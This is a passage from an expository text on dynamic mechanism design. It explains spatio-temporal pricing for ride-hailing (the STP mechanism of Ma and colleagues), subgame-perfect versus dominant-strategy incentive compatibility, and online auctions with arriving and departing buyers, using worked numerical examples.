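The same holds for every driver in the model. Let W(D, R) be the highest welfare that the drivers D and the riders R can achieve, and let i′ be an exact copy of driver i. Her lowest and highest equilibrium utilities are

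Φᵢ = W(D ∪ {i′}, R) − W(D, R) and Ψᵢ = W(D, R) − W(D \ {i}, R).

We can use the dual to show that her utility πᵢ cannot fall outside this range. Suppose a copy of driver i joins and prices stay the same. The copy could earn at most πᵢ, and nobody else could do better than before. Total welfare with the copy is therefore at most the old welfare plus πᵢ, so πᵢ is at least Φᵢ. Now suppose instead that driver i leaves and prices stay the same. The remaining utilities still satisfy the dual's constraints, so welfare without her is at most the old welfare minus πᵢ, and πᵢ is therefore at most Ψᵢ. Ma and colleagues use the structure of the flow network to prove that, for each end of the range, there are prices that reach it.

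Ma and colleagues also prove that the drivers' equilibrium utilities form a lattice. For any two equilibrium plans, some equilibrium plan gives each driver the higher of her two utilities, and another gives each driver the lower. So one set of prices, called driver-optimal, is best for all the drivers at once, and another, called driver-pessimal, is worst for all of them. Since welfare is the same at every equilibrium, whatever the drivers gain from higher prices comes from the riders. They point out that trip prices need not form a lattice, because different prices can leave drivers with the same utilities, as fares of 5 and 3 and fares of 2 and 6 did in the small case.

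### The Super Bowl at equilibrium prices

In the optimal plan, drivers 1 and 2 wait at the stadium and driver 3 brings a rider there from B. At 10:00 driver 3 takes one rider to B and then exits, while the other two drivers take the riders who value their trips at 100 and 90 to A. The four rides are worth 300 in total. The trips and the waiting cost 80 and the early exit costs 5, so welfare is 215, compared with 25 under myopic pricing.

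A fourth driver starting at either B or C could reach the stadium by 10:00 and carry the rider who values the trip to A at 80. That would cost 30, for a gain of 50, so every driver's utility at driver-pessimal prices is 50.

The same reasoning gives the price of each trip. Let Φ(a, t) be the welfare that one more working driver at place a and time t would add. The driver-pessimal price of a trip is

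Φ(origin at departure) − Φ(destination at arrival) + cost of the trip.

| Trip | Start | Extra driver at origin | Extra driver at destination | Trip cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | 9:50 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| B to C | 9:50 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| B to A | 9:50 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 70 |
| Within B | 10:00 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 20 |
| C to B | 10:00 | 60 | −5 | 10 | 75 |
| C to A | 10:00 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

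The negative entries are for places where an extra driver would find no rider and could only exit early.

Drivers 1 and 2 each collect 80 and bear costs of 10 for waiting and 20 for driving, which leaves 50. Driver 3 collects 0 and then 75, and bears trip costs of 20 and an exit cost of 5, which also leaves 50. No other path pays more at these prices. For example, a driver who left the stadium at 9:50 for 55 and then collected 20 for the trip within B would have 75 − 20 − 5 = 50. The four riders who travel gain a total of 65 and the three drivers earn 150, which add up to the 215.

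Other equilibrium prices divide the 215 differently. Let q be the fare from C to A at 10:00 and r the fare from B to C at 9:50. The fare q must be at least 80, or the rider left behind would want a car, and at most 90, or one of the planned riders would drop out. For similar reasons, r lies between 0 and 10. Drivers 1 and 2 each earn q − 30, and driver 3 earns q − 30 + r. At the highest fares, they earn 60, 60 and 70. Each driver's earnings then equal the amount by which welfare would fall if that driver were absent.

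This example also shows the lattice. Fares of q = 85 and r = 10 give the three drivers utilities of 55, 55 and 65, while q = 90 and r = 0 give each driver 60. Taking the higher utility for each driver gives 60, 60 and 65, which q = 90 and r = 5 would produce. Taking the lower utility for each gives 55, 55 and 60, which q = 85 and r = 5 would produce.

### Why a fare depends on what comes next

The two trips that leave B at 9:50 take equally long and cost the driver the same, yet at driver-pessimal prices the rider pays 0 to go to the stadium and 70 to go to A. The difference comes entirely from where the trips leave the driver. At 10:00 an extra driver is worth 60 at the stadium, where drivers are needed, and −10 at A, where she has nothing to do. A rate that depends only on the origin would give both trips the same price.

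Timing has a similar effect on the trip from C to B. At 9:50 two drivers and two riders are at the stadium, so a fare between 10 and 20 would balance the local market. But a driver who leaves then gives up the 50 she could earn by waiting, and with only 5 to gain at B afterward, she needs a fare of at least 55. Neither rider would pay that much, so both go without a car. Better planning hurts these two riders but helps three of the riders leaving the game. When the game ends, the fare for this trip rises from 55 to 75, rather than from 10 to at least 100, because drivers have waited for the crowd.

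Drivers still have a reason to care about a trip's destination when the platform hides it. Ma and colleagues cite Cook et al. (2018), who found that when a platform conceals destinations until pick-up, experienced drivers call riders to ask where they are going and cancel the trips that are not worthwhile.

How much destination pricing matters depends on the market. Ma and colleagues report that Bimpikis et al. (2019) found in simulations that it earned little more profit than pricing by origin alone. The Bimpikis model assumes steady demand and an unlimited supply of drivers at a fixed cost, so it leaves out the sudden shortage behind the Super Bowl example. Bimpikis et al. also measure profit, whereas Ma and colleagues measure welfare.

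Ma and colleagues compare driver-pessimal and myopic prices in simulations, with 1,000 random cases for each setting. In one setting, a morning rush hour, many commuters travel from a residential area to downtown. The return trip costs the driver 3, but its driver-pessimal price is almost always 0 because she can pick up another commuter at the other end. The myopic platform charges the full 3 and has far too few cars in the residential area, so commuters there pay much more. In a setting with a sports event, all 15 drivers who start at the stadium leave before the event ends under myopic pricing, and only about five others arrive in time for the crowd. Ma and colleagues made up the demand in these cases, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real city.

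The equilibrium conditions compare a driver's paths at fixed prices, so they do not guarantee that she will follow her dispatch if the platform recalculates prices along the way, as it did in the two-district example.

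## How it differs from dominant-strategy incentive compatibility

Under SPIC, following her dispatches is a driver's best choice at any point, as long as the other drivers follow theirs from then on. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) requires following to be best for her whatever the others do. Vickrey's sealed-bid auction is DSIC, but this property is much harder to achieve when people act more than once.

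### Rivals who react

For truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy in a sealed-bid auction, it only has to be best against every possible set of rival bids. In a mechanism that runs over several periods, rivals can make their later moves depend on the agent's earlier ones, so a dominant strategy has to be best against every plan rivals could use to respond, even an implausible one.

Suppose two second-price auctions are held one after the other. Agent 1 values each item at 10 and wants both. Agent 2 plans to bid 6 in the first auction. In the second, she will bid 10 if agent 1 won the first item and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 bids 10 in the second auction in either case.

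| Agent 1's first bid | Gain in first auction | Agent 2's second bid | Gain in second auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (truthful) | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 (loses on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Truthful bidding earns agent 1 only 4, while losing the first item on purpose earns 10, so truth is not a dominant strategy. The mechanism is nevertheless SPIC. If agent 2 bids her true value in every auction, nothing that agent 1 does in the first affects the second, and each is then an ordinary second-price auction in which truth is best. (Vickrey's two-sale example, in which truth was not even an equilibrium, had bidders who each wanted only one item.)

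Dominance fails only because agent 2 reacts. Agent 1 still does best by bidding truthfully against any fixed pair of bids, such as 6 and then 10.

Agent 2 might well have such a plan. Suppose she values each item at 6. If both agents bid truthfully, agent 1 wins both items at 6 each and gains 8, while agent 2 gains nothing. If agent 1 instead bids 0 in the first auction, agent 2 wins the first item for free and gains 6, and agent 1 wins the second for free and gains 10. Both agents are better off, and the seller receives 0 instead of 12.

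If ties go to agent 1, these plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the second auction, both agents bid 10 if agent 1 won the first item, and the bids are 10 and 0 if she lost it. In either case, neither agent can gain by changing her bid. So the mechanism has both a truthful equilibrium and a collusive one, and SPIC guarantees only that the truthful one exists.

### Neither property implies the other

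Ma and colleagues define DSIC by a driver's total payoff over the whole horizon. It therefore compares strategies only from the start, not from later points, even though it looks like the stronger property.

The mechanism in the example of the driver with two dispatches was not SPIC, because she would refuse the second after missing the first. It is DSIC, however, because she is the only driver and earns the most by following both dispatches, so following both is a dominant strategy. DSIC therefore does not imply SPIC, and the two auctions show that the converse is also false.

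A third property implies both. Suppose that following is best at every history and whatever the others do:

Uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ | hₜ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | hₜ)

for every history hₜ, every driver i, every alternative strategy σᵢ and every list σ₋ᵢ of the others' strategies. If we let the others follow their dispatches, so that σ₋ᵢ = σ₋ᵢ*, this becomes the definition of SPIC. If we look only at the start, it becomes DSIC.

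| Property | Others' behavior from now on | Histories | Two auctions | Driver with two dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIC | Anything | The start only | Fails | Holds |
| SPIC | As asked | All | Holds | Fails |
| Dominance at every history | Anything | All | Fails | Fails |

Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), a driver doesn't need to predict her colleagues' behavior, because following the mechanism is best for her whatever they do. Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility (SPIC) guarantees that following it is still best after she or her colleagues have made mistakes, provided the others follow it from then on.

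The differences shrink if each agent acts only once. In *Online Mechanisms*, Parkes (2007) mostly studies rules under which each agent makes a single report and learns nothing about the others' reports beforehand. The agent then has no later move to get wrong, and her rivals cannot react to her report. Truthful reporting can be a dominant strategy in this setting, although agents can lie about when they are present as well as about what they would pay.

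### Auctions whose buyers come and go

In Parkes's main example, a seller can make one ice cream cone an hour, and a cone melts if nobody buys it. Each of three buyers wants one cone.

| Buyer | Present in periods | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 only | 60 |

Suppose the seller holds a second-price auction every hour. If everyone is truthful, buyer 1 gets the first cone for 80 and gains 20, and buyer 2 gets the second for 60. But buyer 1 can do better by bidding 61. Buyer 2 then gets the first cone for 61, and buyer 1 gets the second for 60 and gains 40. She can also hide her arrival until period 2 and again buy for 60. A bidder cannot influence the price she pays in a single second-price auction, but in a sequence of them she can do so by choosing which rivals to face.

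Parkes removes the incentive to hide by changing only the payments. The highest bidder still gets each cone, but every winner now pays her critical value, the lowest value she could have reported, with the same arrival and departure, and still received a cone during her stay. Buyer 1 would have got at least the second cone with any report above 60, so she pays 60 and gains 40, as much as she could have gained by hiding. Buyer 2 also pays 60. The seller collects each payment when the buyer leaves, because the price depends on who arrives before then.

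Truth is now a dominant strategy, though buyers may find this harder to see than in a single auction. (A stricter notion, obvious strategy-proofness, deals with that problem.)

Critical values work only with some allocation rules. In *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005) proved that some payment rule makes truth dominant if and only if the allocation rule meets a condition they call monotonicity. Under this condition, a buyer who gets an item must also get one when she reports a higher value together with the same or an earlier arrival and the same or a later departure. Their result assumes that a buyer cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than she really does.

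Monotonicity is sufficient because a buyer cannot lower her critical value by lying. Her reported value does not affect it and only decides whether she gets an item at that price, as in Vickrey's auction. The only other lie available to her is to report a shorter stay, which never lowers the critical value under a monotone rule.

An auction gives buyers a reason to misreport if it would serve a buyer who values the item at 8 and leaves after period 1, but not a buyer who values it at 10 and stays for both periods. The first buyer pays at most 8, so the second could gain at least 2 by reporting the first buyer's value and departure time.

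This argument assumes that losers receive no money. In a counterexample from Parkes, a buyer values the item at 10 and may or may not be able to stay for a second period. The auction sells her the item for 8 if she has to leave, and pays her 100 but gives her no item if she can stay. She has no reason to lie in either case, even though the rule is not monotone.

Monotonicity also helps a designer repair a faulty auction. In another of Parkes's examples, a seller has one item and expects six buyers. The seller records the first two bids, then sells to the next buyer who bids more than both, at the higher of the two. The first buyer values the item at 6 and is present from period 1 to period 7. The next three arrive in periods 3, 4 and 6 with values of 2, 4 and 8. The first two bids are 6 and 2, so the fourth buyer gets the item for 6. If the first buyer waits until period 5 to bid, the first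 two bids are 2 and 4, and she gets the item for 4. The rule is not monotone because she would lose the item by bidding earlier.

Parkes's fix adds a step when the second bid arrives. The seller offers the item to the higher bidder, if she is still there, for the amount the other buyer bid. The first buyer then gets the item for 2 by being truthful.

### What dominance costs in these auctions

The ice cream auction with critical values does not always produce the best allocation. Suppose one buyer values a cone at 10 and can wait, and another values it at 9 but must leave after period 1. The auction gives the first cone to the buyer with the higher value, and nobody is left to buy the second. The total value is 10, whereas serving the impatient buyer first would have given 19.

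Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that such an auction always achieves at least half of the value possible with perfect foresight. If the best plan serves a buyer whom the auction never serves, the auction must have sold to someone who valued the item at least as much at the time the plan serves that buyer. Each winner can displace only one such buyer, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the auction's outcome.

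They also proved that no deterministic auction (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee more than half if truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy. The reason is that possible future arrivals restrict what the auction can do now. Suppose, for example, that an auction guaranteed 55%, and that X values an item at 11 and Y values it at 10.

- If X must leave after period 1 and Y can stay, the auction has to serve both, because 11 out of 21 is only 52%. The same would be true if X's value were 10.5, so X pays at most 10.5.
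- If Y must leave and X can stay, the auction again has to serve both. The same would be true if Y's value were 9.5, so Y pays at most 9.5.

Now suppose X and Y can both stay, and a third buyer arrives in period 2 with a value of a million. The third buyer has to get the second item, so either X or Y gets no item. The one who gets no item could have gained at least 0.5 by claiming to be leaving after period 1.

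Some loss would remain even if every buyer were honest. Lavi and Nisan (2015), in *Online Ascending Auctions for Gradually Expiring Items*, cite a proof by Hajek (2001) that no deterministic rule without knowledge of the future can guarantee more than about 62%. Requiring dominant strategies therefore lowers the best possible guarantee by at most 12 percentage points.

The loss is far greater if buyers can also claim to be leaving later than they are. Lavi and Nisan proved that no deterministic auction can then make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and also guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value. According to Hajiaghayi and colleagues, such an auction of M items can guarantee at most 1/M of that value.

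Parkes gives a proof of a similar result. Suppose an auction guarantees some fixed share. If it makes a patient buyer wait, newcomers with enormous values may take every later item, and she would have done better to claim to be leaving at once. The auction also cannot offer patient buyers a lower price, because impatient buyers would then claim to be patient. It therefore has to serve a patient buyer in period 1 or not at all. With ten patient buyers of roughly equal value and ten periods, it sells one item instead of ten.

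Whether buyers can make such claims depends on the setting. A café that auctions access to its wireless network can require customers to stay as long as they said they would. A computing service can run a job early but hold back the result until the customer's stated deadline.

A refundable deposit can also work. In one of Parkes's examples, a buyer who values an item at 1 pays 3 for it in period 1 and gets 2.01 back if she sends a message in period 2. A buyer who can stay pays 0.99 in total, but one who has to leave would lose the refund, so she does not pretend she can stay.

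Delayed payment is another practical drawback. Che and Choi (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, study an auction designed to maximize revenue from buyers who wait in a queue. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, but a winner's payment may depend on how busy the market is after she receives her item. They show that the seller can avoid this delay by settling for periodic ex post incentive compatibility, under which truthful reporting is best whatever the current state, provided that future agents are truthful.

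Compte, Lavi and Segev, in *Efficiency of Sequential English Auctions with Dynamic Arrivals*, avoid the delay in a simpler setting, where buyers arrive over time but never leave before the last sale. The price in each auction rises until the number of bidders still in equals the number of items left, and one of them buys at that price. With two items and three bidders who value an item at 10, 8 and 5, the price stops at 5. The remaining bidder who does not get the first item then competes for the second with the bidder at 5 and any newcomers, so waiting cannot get her a price below 5.

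Truthful bidding is an equilibrium here whatever the others' values and arrival times. But it is not dominant, because bidders can see each other drop out. A rival could plan to leave the second auction at once if she saw this bidder leave the first at a price of zero, and then this bidder could do better by leaving early than by bidding truthfully. Compte and colleagues' auction guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value. They prove that no deterministic auction can guarantee more if it makes truthful bidding dominant and collects payment at the time of sale.

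### Settling for a set of reasonable strategies

Hajiaghayi and colleagues avoided Lavi and Nisan's negative result by restricting the lies buyers could tell. In work first presented in 2005, Lavi and Nisan instead weakened the equilibrium concept without restricting those lies.

The mechanism adapts an auction by Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1986) in which several items are on sale at once. Each item has a current price and a provisional winner. A bidder can take over an item by raising its price by a small fixed step, and she can hold only one item at a time. When bidding stops in period 1, the auctioneer sells only the item that is about to expire. New bidders then join, and bidding resumes from the prices at which it stopped.

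If all the buyers are present from the start, bidding on whichever item is currently cheapest is an equilibrium, and it maximizes welfare apart from a small loss due to the price steps. If some buyers arrive later, a buyer's best bid depends on what they expect. A buyer who expects strong competition tomorrow should be willing to pay more for today's item.

Lavi and Nisan therefore consider a range of strategies instead of predicting a single one. They call a buyer semi-myopic if she keeps bidding as long as some item costs less than her value, whichever item she chooses. If all buyers behave this way, the auction achieves at least a third of the best possible welfare, regardless of how many buyers and items there are or what the buyers believe about the future.

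To justify the prediction, they define a set-Nash equilibrium, which assigns each player i a set of strategies Rᵢ. Whatever strategies the other players choose from their sets, player i must have a best reply within her own. If every set contains a single strategy, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Their auction has a set-Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is semi-myopic.

The definition is fairly weak. It holds trivially if every set contains all possible strategies and best replies exist, so it is useful only when the sets are small enough to imply something about the outcome. A player may also use an equally good reply outside her set. Set-Nash equilibrium relies less than SPIC on predicting exactly what the others will do. But it compares whole strategies from the start of the game, so it does not require players to play well after every deviation.

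### A dispatch plan that never changes

A ride-hailing platform can easily achieve dominant-strategy incentive compatibility if it never replans. Ma and colleagues consider a platform that announces a competitive equilibrium plan at time 0 and keeps to it whatever happens. Drivers may go where they like, but each can pick up only the riders assigned to her in the plan, and she gets the announced fare for each of those trips she completes.

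Following the plan is then a dominant strategy. On any other path, a driver collects at most the fares for her assigned trips along it, which cannot exceed the total price of all the trips on that path. In competitive equilibrium, she would earn no more than on her own path even if she collected that total. This holds whatever the other drivers do, because their actions don't change her riders or her fares.

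This result covers drivers only. Ma and colleagues show that a rider may still gain by misreporting what a trip is worth to her.

The problem arises when someone makes a mistake. In the Super Bowl example, suppose that driver 3 stays at B at 9:50 instead of taking her first rider to the stadium. At 10:00 her second rider, whose trip back to B is worth 100, is at the stadium without a car. A rider whose trip is worth 20 is waiting at B, where driver 3 is, but the plan does not assign that rider to her. Drivers 1 and 2 still take their riders, whose trips are worth 100 and 90, to A.

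From 10:00 on, this produces rides worth 190. The two trips cost 40 and driver 3's going home at once costs 10, so welfare is 140. A better plan would send driver 2 to the stranded rider instead of the one worth 90, and let driver 3 serve the rider at B. The rides would then be worth 220, and the trips and early exits would cost 50, so welfare would be 170.

The loss can be much greater. If the stranded rider valued the trip at 10,000, the fixed plan would still produce 140, while the better plan would produce 10,070.

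Under the fixed plan, driver 3 has no dispatch to follow after her mistake. A mechanism can still be DSIC when this happens, but Ma and colleagues define SPIC only for mechanisms that always give every available driver a dispatch.

### Why good replanning conflicts with dominance

A platform could instead make a new plan after each deviation. Ma and colleagues prove that this cannot preserve dominance if the new plans are to be as good as the original. According to their theorem, following dispatches is not a dominant strategy under any mechanism that meets four conditions from every history onward:

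- Welfare is as high as possible.
- No rider pays more than her trip is worth to her.
- The platform does not pay out more than it collects.
- Drivers in the same situation earn the same, and no rider would prefer the outcome of another rider who wants the same trip.

The proof uses the two-district example from earlier, in which driving is free. At time 1, one rider in B values a trip within B at 8, and three riders in A value a trip within A at 6, 5 and 4. Driver 1 is meant for B and driver 2 for A.

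Now suppose driver 2 disobeys and goes to B.

If driver 1 follows her dispatch, both drivers are in B at time 1, where there is only one rider, who pays at most 8. The platform cannot add money of its own and must treat the two drivers equally, so driver 1 gets at most 4.

If driver 1 goes to A instead, she is the only driver there. To maximize welfare, the platform must send her to the rider who values the trip at 6. That rider has to pay at least 5, because at any lower price the rider with a value of 5 would also want the trip. Driver 1 therefore gets at least 5.

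Driver 1 thus does better to disobey whenever driver 2 disobeys, so following instructions is not a dominant strategy. Driver 2 only has to go to the wrong district at the same moment. She does not react to anything, unlike agent 2 in the two auctions.

The last step assumes that driver 1 receives the rider's fare. The third condition does not guarantee this, because it rules out a deficit but lets the platform keep a surplus. The proof still works if the platform takes a fixed commission. If it keeps a quarter of every fare, driver 1 gets at most 3 by following and at least 3.75 by disobeying. But if the platform may keep any amount, it could pay the drivers nothing and still meet all four conditions, since driving is free in this example. No driver could then gain by disobeying. The proof must therefore also assume that the drivers receive the fares or a fixed share of them. It leaves open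 whether a different example could establish the theorem without that assumption.

### What giving up each condition would allow

The theorem differs from the result about fixed plans because it requires the conditions to hold from every history onward. The fixed plan would be enough if the platform had to meet the conditions only as long as everybody followed it.

Dominance is trivially possible without maximum welfare, since a platform that never served anyone could meet the other three conditions. It is more useful to ask what share of maximum welfare a platform can guarantee after every history while keeping dominance. For the ice cream auction, that share is exactly one half. Ma and colleagues give no such figure for dispatch, and the Super Bowl example shows that the fixed plan cannot guarantee any positive share.

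Without the budget limit, a platform could meet all the other conditions and make following its instructions a dominant strategy at every history. It would replan after each deviation with competitive equilibrium prices and pay a driver a bonus for every period in which she does as asked, including when it asks her to go home or not to start. The bonus would have to exceed anything she could gain from better trips later, so that a single refusal would always lose her money, whatever the other drivers did. Drivers in the same situation would still earn the same, because each would be due the same bonuses for the rest of the horizon.

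This would be very expensive. In the two-district example, no driver can collect more than 8 in fares, so a bonus of 9 per period is enough. Over two periods, the two drivers would receive 36 in bonuses, although the rides are worth only 14 in total. Ma and colleagues do not work out the smallest subsidy that would be enough.

Each of the remaining conditions also matters to the proof, and dropping any one of them removes the conflict in the two-district example:

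- If riders could be made to pay more than a trip is worth to them, the platform could charge the rider in B 10 and give each driver 5. With a fare of 5 in A, driver 1 would gain nothing by going there.
- If drivers in the same situation could earn different amounts, the platform could give the whole fare of 8 to driver 1, who was supposed to be in B, and nothing to driver 2.
- If riders could envy one another, the platform could charge the rider in A only 4 and leave behind somebody willing to pay 5. Driver 1 would then earn 4 in either district.

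The first is impractical because riders would stop asking for cars. The second is closer to what a dispatcher might do, but a driver's pay would then depend on more than where she is and when. In all three cases, the example shows only that this proof would no longer work. A mechanism must work for every possible set of riders and drivers, and Ma and colleagues do not establish whether dropping any one of these conditions would make that possible.

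A platform can also keep all four conditions by requiring SPIC instead of dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Driver 1 wanted to disobey her dispatch only because she expected driver 2 to disobey at the same moment, and SPIC does not require following the dispatch to be her best choice in that case.

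## Replanning after a deviation: when following dispatches is an equilibrium

A platform that never changes its plan gives drivers a dominant strategy, but one mistake can leave riders stranded. Replanning after each mistake solves that problem, but it also lets a driver trigger new prices by refusing a dispatch, and she will do so if the new prices suit her better.

The platform can't punish her for this, because temporal consistency requires it to plan after a deviation as if the horizon began at that moment. But it can still choose how often to recalculate prices, and which competitive equilibrium prices to use when there are several. Ma and colleagues show that these two choices determine whether following dispatches is an equilibrium.

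### Lowest prices, recalculated every period

The obvious method of recalculating the lowest prices every few minutes failed in the earlier two-district example, where driving is free. Driver 1 starts in district B, where one rider values a trip at 8. Driver 2 starts in district A, where three riders value trips at 6, 5 and 4. The best plan keeps both drivers where they are, for a welfare of 14.

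At time 0, the driver-pessimal price of each trip is 5. A third driver could add 5 by carrying the rider in A who values a trip at 5. This holds even if the third driver appears in B at time 1, because the platform could then send driver 1 to A in advance.

By time 1, it is too late for that, and a second driver in B would have nobody to carry, so the recalculated price there falls to 0. If driver 1 goes to A instead, she earns 4, because a third driver there could still add 4. Her move lowers welfare from 14 to 11.

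The original price of 5 would still have balanced supply and demand at time 1, since any price from 0 to 8 does so with one driver and one rider in B. The platform drops the price to 0 only because its rule always picks the lowest such price, which falls once driver 1 has committed to B.

### Highest prices, recalculated after a deviation

Suppose the platform instead uses driver-optimal prices and keeps them until somebody deviates. Each driver then earns her marginal product, which is the welfare that would be lost without her. (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a standard way of rewarding honesty, rest on the same idea.)

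This works in the two-district example. Without driver 1, driver 2 would go to B and carry the rider with a value of 8. Welfare would fall from 14 to 8, so driver 1 earns the difference, 6. If driver 1 goes to A instead, she earns 11 − 6 = 5.

Ma and colleagues give another example in which it fails. The example has three locations and three periods, and driving is again free. B and C are one period apart, and A is two periods from both. Two drivers start at B, and three riders want trips.

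| Trip | Start | Rider's value |
|---|---|---|
| Within C | Time 1 | 1 |
| Within C | Time 2 | 5 |
| Within A | Time 2 | 1 |

The best plan sends driver 1 to C, where she carries two riders, and driver 2 to A, for a welfare of 7. If either driver were missing, the other would go to C and produce 6. Each driver's marginal product is therefore 1, and the two fares in C add up to 1.

Now suppose driver 1 stays at B for one period while driver 2 sets off for A. Driver 1 misses the rider who wanted a trip at time 1, but she can still reach C in time for the rider with a value of 5. Driver 2 cannot, so the platform would lose the full 5 without driver 1. When the platform recalculates, it pays her 5, compared with 1 for following her dispatches. Welfare falls from 7 to 6.

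Her marginal product rises because driver 2 could have replaced her at time 0 but cannot at time 1. A driver can therefore gain by waiting until other drivers have committed elsewhere.

A compromise between the lowest and highest prices fails in this example too. At the lowest (driver-pessimal) prices, driver 1 earns 0 whether she follows or waits, because a third driver would have nobody to carry. If the platform instead sets her utility a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest, she earns λ by following and 5λ by waiting, so she waits for any λ above 0. Ma and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that drivers' incentives depend on using the lowest prices.

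Another problem with recalculating driver-optimal prices in every period is that drivers who start in the same position can earn different amounts. In this example, driver 1 would earn 6 and driver 2 only 1 if both followed their dispatches.

### The STP mechanism

The spatio-temporal pricing (STP) mechanism uses the lowest prices but recalculates them only when it has to:

- At the start, the platform finds a plan that maximizes welfare and sets driver-pessimal prices for every trip.
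- As long as every driver follows her dispatches, it keeps both the plan and the prices.
- If anybody deviates, it makes a new plan in the next period from the drivers' current positions, again with driver-pessimal prices, and keeps that until the next deviation.

Trip prices are the driver-pessimal prices defined earlier. Each equals the cost of the trip plus Φ at the origin minus Φ at the destination on arrival, where Φ is the welfare one more working driver would add. The platform calculates Φ when it makes the plan, so Φ reflects everything the other drivers could still do at that point.

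The table shows what driver 1 earns by following her dispatches and by her best deviation.

| Pricing rule | Two districts: follow | Two districts: deviate | Three locations: follow | Three locations: deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest prices, recalculated every period | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest prices, recalculated after a deviation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| STP | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the two-district example, STP keeps the price in B at 5 after driver 1 stays there as asked. If she goes to A instead, the platform recalculates and she gets 4. In the three-location example, she earns 0 whatever she does, so she has no reason to wait, but no reason to go to C either.

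### Why no deviation pays

Ma and colleagues prove that the STP mechanism is subgame-perfect incentive compatible for every set of riders and drivers in their model. The proof begins with what a driver earns if she follows the plan.

On a single trip, a driver earns the price minus the cost, which by the formula is Φ at the origin minus Φ at the destination. Over several trips, the destination of each is the origin of the next, so the values in between cancel, leaving Φ at her starting point minus Φ at her end point. At time T, an extra driver is worth 0. If the plan has her leave earlier, Φ at that point is the negative of the exit cost, which offsets the exit cost she bears. Trips without a rider fit the same pattern, because their price is 0.

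Driver 3 in the Super Bowl example starts at a point where Φ is 50, drives to one where it is 60 and ends at one where it is −5. She earns (50 − 60) + (60 + 5) on her two trips and then pays 5 to exit, for a total of 50.

So at any point in the plan, a driver who follows dispatches from then on earns exactly what an extra driver at her place and time would add to welfare. By the single-deviation principle, we only need to compare this with what she would earn if she deviated once and then followed the new plan.

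To make that comparison, let x be the place and time her dispatch would bring her to, let y be where she goes instead, and let c be her cost of getting to y. Assume the other drivers follow their dispatches in this period. Let F(x) be the highest welfare possible from the next period on if she is at x. Let F(x, y) be the highest welfare if she is at x and an exact copy of her is at y, and let F(y, y) be the highest welfare if both are at y.

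If she deviates, the platform makes a new plan and pays her what another driver at y would add. Her utility is

F(y, y) − F(y) − c.

If she follows, she earns what an extra driver at her current position would add. That extra driver could go to y without a rider while everyone else keeps to the plan for this period. Her utility from following is therefore at least

F(x, y) − F(x) − c.

The remaining step is to show that F(x, y) − F(x) is at least as large as F(y, y) − F(y). In words, the copy at y must be worth at least as much when the driver is at x as when she is also at y.

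In the two-district example, driver 1's dispatch keeps her in B, so x is B, and y is A. Driver 2 is in A throughout.

| Driver 1 | Her copy | Values of the rides | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| In B | None | 8, 6 | 14 |
| In B | In A | 8, 6, 5 | 19 |
| In A | None | 6, 5 | 11 |
| In A | In A | 6, 5, 4 | 15 |

The copy in A adds 5 if driver 1 is in B, but only 4 if she is in A, because she then takes the rider with a value of 5 and a further driver there would get the rider with a value of 4. Driver 1 earns these same amounts, 5 by following and 4 by deviating.

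This holds in general because of an exchange property of flow problems, which Ma and colleagues take from Kazuo Murota's work on discrete convex analysis. A function with this property is called M♮-concave ("M-natural concave"). Two imaginary cities can illustrate the property for the comparison needed here. They have the same riders and the same other drivers, and each uses its best plan. The driver and her copy are both at y in the first city, while in the second she is at x and has no copy.

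We compare the traffic in the two cities link by link and trace the differences along trails, which run forward on links where the first city has more cars and backward on links where it has fewer. Two more cars start from y in the first city than in the second, so two trails begin there. One ends at x, where the second city has a car that the first lacks. The other runs to the end point of the network.

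Exchange the two cities' traffic along the trail that runs to the end point. The first city then has one car starting at y, and the second has one at x and one at y. Their combined welfare is the same as before, because each link still carries the same total traffic. No rider's link carries more than one car, so both plans are possible. But they may no longer be the best plans for the cars each city now has. With the best plans, combined welfare can only be higher, so

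F(x, y) + F(y) ≥ F(y, y) + F(x).

Rearranging this gives the inequality we needed.

In the small case, welfare is 15 in the first city and 14 in the second, for a total of 29. Moving the car that carries the rider with a value of 4 to the second city changes these figures to 11 and 18. The rider with a value of 5 is still waiting in the second city, so the car can take that rider instead, which would raise welfare there to 19 and the total to 30.

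The property would fail if cars complemented one another. Suppose a party of eight will travel only if two cars come at once. The second car is then worth more because the first is already there. The model excludes such cases because every rider needs just one car.

The remaining deviations involve leaving or starting work. An extra driver could always exit at once, so Φ is never below minus the exit cost. A driver therefore cannot gain by leaving early. A driver who has not started work can always earn 0 by staying at home, and she never gets less than that under the plan. If the platform asks a driver to leave or not to start and she works anyway, the same exchange argument applies, except that the second city has no car at x.

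The theorem also shows that each new plan maximizes welfare from then on and treats drivers in the same position equally, because the plan is a competitive equilibrium for the drivers and riders who remain. Whatever the drivers do, no rider pays more than a trip is worth to her, and the drivers receive everything the riders pay.

### The Super Bowl after a refusal

Suppose again that driver 3 in the Super Bowl example stays at B at 9:50 instead of taking her first rider to the stadium. Unlike the fixed plan, the STP mechanism switches at 10:00 to the better plan described earlier. Driver 2 picks up the stranded rider, driver 3 serves the rider within B, and the rider who values a trip to A at 90 no longer gets a ride. An additional driver at the stadium could take that rider to A at a cost of 20, so Φ at the stadium rises from 60 to 70.

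| Trip at 10:00 | Price in the original plan | Price after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium to A | 80 | 90 |
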